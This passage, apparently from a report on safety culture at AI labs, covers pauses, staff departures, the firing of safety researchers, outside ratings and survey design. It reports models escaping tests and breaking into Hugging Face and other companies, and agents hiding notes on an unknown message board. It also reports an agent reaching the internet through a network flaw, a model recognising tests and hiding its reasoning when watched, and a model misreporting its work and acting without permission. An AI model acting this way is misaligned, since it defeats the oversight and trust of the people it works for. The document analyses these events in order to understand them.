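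In a farewell message quoted by Goldman (2024), Leike told OpenAI's staff that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed. He did not say that the safety problem had turned out to be too hard. He seems to have still trusted his colleagues' ability but no longer expected to be heard.

### Where its people went

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures by people known for their concern about safety. OpenAI had reportedly fired at least two of them for allegedly leaking information. Only three of the ten researchers and policy staff credited on a Superalignment announcement from December 2023 were still at the company. Fortune reported that one of those three had also left by August, as had co-founder John Schulman.

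That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained there. He said the others had not coordinated their exits and were "individually giving up", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He did not know everyone's reasons, and some would probably have changed jobs anyway.

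Leike, Schulman and Sutskever seem to have given up on OpenAI rather than on safety work. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic to do safety research, and Sutskever founded a company to build safe superintelligence. Counting only the people who stayed at OpenAI would therefore exaggerate how much safety work stopped. Moving still disrupts their research, because researchers who change companies usually leave behind their code, their data and access to the models they were studying.

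OpenAI also reorganised its other safety teams. In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Madry, who led the team responsible for severe risks, to a job focused on AI reasoning. OpenAI said he would still work on core safety problems, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. In October it closed the AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time, saying he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for human-level AI.

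A power struggle could explain part of this. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, with Sutskever's support, and reinstated him after 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding it. Sutskever was rarely seen afterwards. His team might have lost influence even if the company had given it plenty of computing power. But the reported refusals of chips are hard to explain by a falling-out alone, because a company short of chips would also have refused them if it cared more about its next product.

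### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion a week earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the models also got into four other services. The agents had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the work it considered riskiest.

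OpenAI had already faced a smaller setback of the same sort. Employees were trying out a model designed to work on one task for a long time, and it failed in ways that the tests before its internal release had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to the model and used its failures to design new tests, so the setback gave the safety staff more to work on.

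After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI immediately stopped its newest models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then allowed each kind of work to resume separately. It paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI wrote that the changes had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

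Much of the research had to wait until engineers could move it to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Because this made other researchers wait longer, it is better evidence of the company's priorities than a statement that safety matters. Two years earlier, by contrast, OpenAI's Superalignment team had reportedly not been given priority when it asked for chips.

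OpenAI's reasoning also differed from NASA's before the shuttle accidents. Early in August, the company tested an upcoming model called Astra and concluded that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, without first requiring proof that the model was dangerous.

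Rising confidence does not seem to have caused any of this. Axios reported that Altman called the breach the first he had felt "viscerally". According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, said that researchers had become more worried as they learned how long the problem had lasted. His remark is second-hand, and there is no survey of what OpenAI's safety teams believed that month.

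The pause has several other explanations. OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level for hacking, so its executives could not have continued without breaking a published promise. They may also have feared losing staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

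OpenAI has since been rewriting the framework, with fair reason, since much of it dates from 2023, when the dangers were mostly hypothetical. But a company that rewrites a rule just after losing money by following it may be tempted to make the next pause optional.

### A launch and a second escape

OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, then released the model 27 days later, on 3 September. By the time of release, it had concluded that the model did have these abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking.

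Some of Astra's testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI launched it anyway, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). The model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. 80,000 Hours wants AI development to slow down, and its account does not explain how OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against its new protections. Still, the case shows that safety staff can influence some decisions and not others, because their findings changed how OpenAI trained and guarded the model, but the testers' remaining uncertainty did not stop the launch.

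On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to be working offline used a flaw in OpenAI's network to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms applied to this one, staff should have paused the run by the 45th minute unless they could show that the alarm was false. Going by those times, the run seems to have continued for nearly two hours longer. Perhaps the system did not give the alarm its highest priority, or staff cut off the agent's connection before they shut down the whole run. If neither is true, staff hesitated to stop expensive work even though a written rule required it.

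OpenAI then took the firmer step of pausing training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several ways to reach the internet, and engineers fixed the flaws. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

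Safety staff at OpenAI therefore had mixed evidence about whether their warnings counted. The company had twice stopped its most valuable work because of what its models did. But despite the cost of the first round of repairs, another agent had reached the internet within a few weeks.

### A cancelled release

During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. The model also sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

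The decision was harder because the model was less prone to giving up on difficult tasks, which OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline while it kept refining the underlying model.

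Bandura's theory predicts that this sort of success would help a tester who doubts that a bad result can affect a launch. The decision was also relatively easy commercially. OpenAI had released the previous Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it already had a new product to sell, and customers do not want an assistant that misreports its own work. A harder test would be a model that customers love and that only the safety team considers dangerous.

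### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In the statement carried by Financial Express, it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described, but it gave no details.

The researchers disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. He had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believed those warnings were the real reason he was fired, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*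 (2026). In a post quoted by KJZZ, Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

Both sides could be partly right. A researcher may break a rule about documents while doing safety work in good faith, and a company may enforce that rule more strictly against a critic. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the three shared and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same.

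Whatever the reason for the firings, they disrupted the work. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Balesni had been coordinating with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and that the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details first. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and would continue working with outside assessors. But even if OpenAI's account is true, an employee who has to answer METR's questions next month may now ask a lawyer before replying. The company could reduce this wariness by explaining more precisely what its staff may share.

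### Anthropic's revised promise

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally committed to stop training more capable models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. From February 2026, it no longer promised to do this regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that tests for dangerous abilities were less conclusive than it had hoped and that governments had been slow to act. In the new version, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on risk.

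This change writes the argument about less responsible rivals into policy. It is reasonable if a pause by one company would achieve little, but it also removes a protection for safety staff. A team that finds the safeguards inadequate can no longer point to a rule, and has to persuade executives that stopping is wise while competitors continue. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

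The revision did not stop Anthropic from pausing. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its lead. Over the summer, it also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models acted without authorisation during security tests.

Anthropic's public statements were a poor guide to its decisions about pausing training. In mid-August, just before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Within three weeks, it disclosed that it had paused training. The announcement left the exact dates unclear, so training may already have stopped when Anthropic published the report.

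Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both companies' pauses but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Safety staff also have an interest in predictable slowdowns, because they cannot easily judge whether another week of testing is worth their time if they do not know what result would stop a training run.

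### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its own security and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

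Anthropic used the time for safety work. It reassigned staff, set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and began checking major technical advances for safety before using them in training. According to Mathur, it had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

The timing counts against the idea that a share sale crowds out safety. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier, the largest such sale on record. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the prospectus filed on 26 October listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to the business. So the company had decided to slow down before it sold the shares, and had told buyers that this might cost them money.

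The same post gives reasons to be less impressed by the delay. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check when training starts. The prospectus said the delay would protect the model from theft, and that protection also benefits shareholders. Anthropic released two new models ten days before the listing, so the delay did not hold up the products that bring in money this winter. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new advanced models, which could cost it more than the delay.

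Investors showed no clear sign of objecting to the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is not evidence that investors liked the delay.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. Anthropic can still do research with its existing models during that time, and its rivals can keep training theirs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development.

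Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This less noticed measure might matter more than a single postponed training run, because waits that apply to every new model can add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That estimate isn't directly comparable to the delay from postponing a training run, since dangerous capabilities could arrive well before superintelligence.

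These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will speed up its own development. They also measure only time, not what people do with it. The six-week delay could be worth far more than two or three days if more than 100 people use it to learn how to catch deception in the next model, or less if they spend it learning their new jobs.

Amodei says he believes the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that good operations solve most problems with today's systems but may not solve those of much more capable ones. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's safety teams could be well staffed, supported by their chief executive, and still working hard on a plan that can't succeed.

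### Whether the cases fit the theories

There is less evidence about Google, but it includes one decision about disclosure. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking skills. Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. There is too little information about Google's safety teams to say what they believed or how their work changed.

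The main decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic compare as follows:

| Decision | Setback or pressure | Reported belief | What happened to safety work | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closes Superalignment, 2024 | Too little computing power | Hope of solving the problem, then distrust of executives | Team ended, and leading members continued elsewhere | Altman's dismissal and return |
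| OpenAI's first pause, August 2026 | Models broke into other companies | Growing worry | Moved to secure systems first | Published promise to pause, fear of resignations |
| GPT-6 Astra released, September 2026 | Rivals' products | Testers unsure whether it was safe | Stronger protections, but no further delay | OpenAI judged the protections sufficient |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Agent reached the internet | Not reported | 11 days of tests and repairs | Publicity after the first breach |
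| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled, September 2026 | Bad test results before a planned launch | Head of safety systems thought it missed the bar | Search for the cause | Customers would dislike the faults too |
| OpenAI fires three researchers, October 2026 | Dispute over sensitive information | The three feared losing the ability to monitor AI | Projects lost experienced staff | Genuine rule-breaking, as OpenAI says |
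| Anthropic revises its policy, February 2026 | Competition | Stopping alone would help careless rivals | Promise to stop dropped, risk reports added | Desire to keep up commercially |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Race with rivals, recent share sale | Safe AI is possible | More staff and better security | Protection against theft, good publicity |

Bandura's theory of persistence fits well with the Superalignment researchers who kept working on the problem at new employers, but it doesn't fit what happened to their team. The team also needed computing power, which its leaders could not get by being confident.

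The theories of overconfidence best fit OpenAI's behaviour before the Hugging Face breach, when it monitored the work it thought was risky and did not notice the message board for months. Unlike the successful students in the experiment by Audia and colleagues, the company changed its methods after the breach, but only once its models had harmed someone else.

Superalignment's closure can't show whether the team's four-year goal was realistic, because the team had less than a quarter of that time and reportedly only a fraction of the computing power it was promised.

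Most of the 2026 decisions fit neither theory, because executives made them and the theories are about the people doing the work. OpenAI's treatment of safety work changed greatly between 2024 and the summer of 2026, yet nothing suggests that its safety teams had become more confident. By then, however, its models had broken into other companies, a published rule required a pause, and the public was watching. This agrees with the interviews at other technology companies, in which power usually mattered before belief did. But the comparison covers only one company at two moments, with different leaders, models and amounts of money.

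The public record probably makes labs look better at persisting with safety work than they are, because companies have good reason to announce a pause but don't announce it when a tester decides that a strange result isn't worth five days' work. If confidence affects anything in these labs, it most likely affects small decisions like the tester's.

In January, Anthropic will have to judge whether its security and alignment work is good enough to begin training a new model. This decision will be more informative than its last one, because if the safety teams say the work is not good enough, executives will have to choose between extending the delay and training a model that shareholders are waiting for.

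## Outside ratings and audits of lab culture

People who rate labs from outside rely on published policies, questionnaires, news reports and, at a few companies, internal documents. These sources help them judge what a company has promised and how it has treated its critics, but contain very little about what safety staff believe. Outsiders also cannot watch staff make decisions, such as when a tester decides whether a strange result is worth five days' work.

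### Scoring what companies write

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A small part of the assessment covers risk culture, including the example set by leaders, employees' awareness of risk and their freedom to speak up. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also trains AI models, got the highest score, 75%, for making awareness of risk part of daily work. Anthropic and xAI scored 50% on risk culture, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less.

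Microsoft's score for internal audit, a related part of the assessment, shows how the researchers turned a framework's wording into a percentage. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention a subject, 25% for limited information, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps. Microsoft wrote that its framework is subject to the company's usual governance, including "independent internal audit". This is a real safeguard, but Microsoft didn't say whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed procedure. The researchers gave it 50%, the highest score of the twelve. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, got 25% because it promised only to audit compliance with its own policy.

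The researchers did not need to see an audit to give these scores. NVIDIA scored 75% for its emergency procedures after promising "regular safety drills". A company that made this promise but never held a drill would get the same score, while one that held monthly drills without writing about them could score zero.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI's 50% for risk culture is therefore evidence only that someone at the company can describe a good culture. The researchers still argue that companies should document their practices publicly. This argument is good for promises that outsiders might enforce, such as a rule about when to halt training, but weaker for culture, because a company can easily write that it welcomes dissent whether or not it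 does.

The scores for decision-making may be more useful, because staff can appeal to a written rule about who decides. OpenAI scored 50% for having a group that can challenge management, though its leaders may also decide without it. Seven companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind used to name three bodies that reviewed its decisions, but a later version of its framework mentions only an "appropriate governance function", which would be less helpful to an employee with bad news.

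### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more kinds of evidence. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C.

One of the six areas is governance, where three of the four indicators concern how employees report problems. The first is whether the company's whistleblowing policy is public. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs. Anthropic had not done so at the time of an earlier index, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. Public criticism and California law may both have contributed to the change. The law now requires frontier developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and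 to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Those updates could do more than the policy itself to make employees confident that they will be heard.

For the second indicator, the institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether it protects contractors. All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their system works, for example by tracking how long investigations take and how often people suffer retaliation. A zero can also mean that the institute found no information.

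The third indicator, the closest to culture, covers whether employees can raise concerns without fear (psychological safety) and whether they trust the company to address them. The institute's suggested benchmark includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". This would measure only psychological safety, and the institute's evidence lists no such survey for any of the companies.

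A company-wide figure could also hide low agreement among safety staff, whose answers matter most. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 50 of them in safety work. If 72% of the other employees agree with the statement but only 40% of the safety staff do, the overall figure is 70.4% and the lab passes. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets an even easier test. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is reminding workers of the whistleblowing policy once a year, which a company could do by email.

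Without surveys, the experts had to judge reporting culture from lawsuits, dismissals, leaks and restrictive contracts. Meta, for example, obtained an arbitration ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. The ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The experts thought such behaviour undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy.

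This is good evidence of how Meta treats a critic, but an absence of reports is harder to interpret. The institute found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and all three still got an F for governance. It also counts a lack of leaks as a good sign, because it assumes the company is solving problems internally. But people may also keep quiet out of fear, as they did in the hospital units that reported few drug errors.

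Five companies appear in both assessments:

| Company | Governance in its safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (Future of Life Institute) | Governance grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 5.6 | C− |
| Meta | 15% | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 1.0 | F |

xAI did slightly better than Google DeepMind for what it wrote about governance in its framework, but much worse once the experts considered other evidence. None of these columns measures culture directly, and the Future of Life Institute says that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. Its evidence also stops on 3 June 2026. The grades therefore take no account of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, or the way either company responded to its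 models' break-ins.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, though Z.ai skipped the part about whistleblowing. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the index began. Mistral, which came last, said that the assessment did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some of the technical criteria may not suit Mistral, because it lets people download and modify its models, but its employees need a safe way to report dangers as much as those at other companies do.

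### Assessors inside the labs

A few outsiders now see much more. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had to work with, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both the original and updated reviews and explained the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed.

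In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators*. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

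It is unclear whether any of these assessors are allowed to study culture. An agreed scope could easily cover models and computer systems but leave out the people who run them. Even so, an assessor who spends months among safety staff will probably learn things that no framework covers, such as which managers people avoid giving bad news to. But assessors who like their hosts, or want to be invited back, may be reluctant to publish what they learn.

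Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would include culture. Auditors would examine the whole company rather than one model at a time, interview staff, and see records of the company's decisions and how it allocates computing power. Such records could have shown how much computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, to protect their independence.

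The proposal also sets out four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but audits at the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At either of these levels, an audit of culture would still depend partly on trusting the company.

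They suggest assessing safety culture periodically and in depth, because it changes more slowly than models do. This makes sense for lasting habits, but the beliefs that make up a safety climate can shift in a week if the lab fires a respected employee. A lab would also need short surveys between the in-depth assessments, and an extra survey after a serious incident.

### Designing a survey of safety teams

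The International Atomic Energy Agency advises nuclear plant operators to assess their culture by combining questionnaires with interviews, focus groups, observation and a review of documents. Each method can reveal something the others miss. A lab could copy this approach and ask an outside organisation to run the assessment.

The questionnaire should have separate questions about how confident staff are that they can build advanced AI, that they can solve safety problems, that their concerns will be heard, and that their company is better than its competitors. The question about solving safety problems needs two parts, one about the team's own task and one about the wider problem. Each team's results should include the agreement index, rWG, as well as the average, because an average can hide one worried expert among four optimists.

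The outside organisation should also link each person's answers from one survey to the next, using a code that the company never sees. Otherwise the average could rise simply because the most doubtful people had resigned.

Answers are hard to keep anonymous in small teams. Suppose a team of five gives an average rating of 3.0 to the statement that a serious flaw would delay a launch. One member resigns, and the average of the remaining four is 3.5. The five ratings added up to 15 and the four add up to 14, so if nobody else changed their answer, the person who left had answered 1. The outside organisation should therefore show the company only the results for larger groups.

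The next step is to compare beliefs with decisions. For every serious finding, the lab would record what the team asked for and what the company did. Someone outside the project should judge how serious the finding is before the company decides how to respond, since people may be tempted to call a flaw minor after ignoring it.

Suppose a team expects the company to act on 20% of its serious findings. If, according to the record, the company acts on 80%, the team is too pessimistic, and its managers could help by describing the launches that its findings changed. If the recorded figure is also 20%, the team is right and needs more authority, and trying to boost its morale would only mislead it.

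The record would omit flaws that people never reported, so the survey should also include a question on whether, in the past three months, respondents decided not to report a suspected flaw because they expected nobody to act on it.

To test whether confidence affects persistence, researchers could survey safety teams about their confidence, then count how many suspected flaws each team finished investigating. They would need many teams with similar authority. The 373 safety staff whom the Bloomberg column counted at four companies would make about 62 teams of six, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.35, the average that Stajkovic and colleagues found between collective efficacy and performance. OpenAI's 200 safety staff would make only 33 teams, and the correlation would have to be about 0.47 to give the same chance, so the labs would probably have to pool their data.

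### When staff have reasons not to answer honestly

The main objection to such a survey is that people will answer strategically. An employee who owns shares may not want the press to see a bad result. One who wants AI development to slow down may say that the company ignores safety findings even if it usually acts on them. Others may fear that their manager will recognise their answers.

Researchers can reduce this fear with a method called *randomised response*. Before saying whether they have dropped a suspected flaw, each person privately rolls a die. Those who roll a one or a two answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and everyone else answers honestly. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission.

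The researchers can still estimate the total. Suppose 60 of 120 people answer "yes". About 40 will have rolled a one or a two, which leaves 20 genuine admissions among the other 80 people, or 25%. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with 8 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly, so the method is useful for a whole department but not for a team of five.

Rolling a die won't stop people who want to mislead, but it may help to ask for predictions that the researchers can check, such as how many of the next ten serious findings will change a launch or a safeguard. People could still exaggerate, but if a group's predictions were wrong in the same direction every time, the researchers would know to treat its other answers with caution.

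How survey results are used also affects how honestly staff answer. If executives' bonuses depended on the score, or a regulator set a pass mark of 70%, managers would have a reason to coach staff on their answers. It would be safer to require the lab to publish only the response rate and what it changed in response to the survey.

Embedded assessors could provide a further check. If a team said in the survey that it reports every serious flaw, an assessor with access to its test logs could see whether it does.
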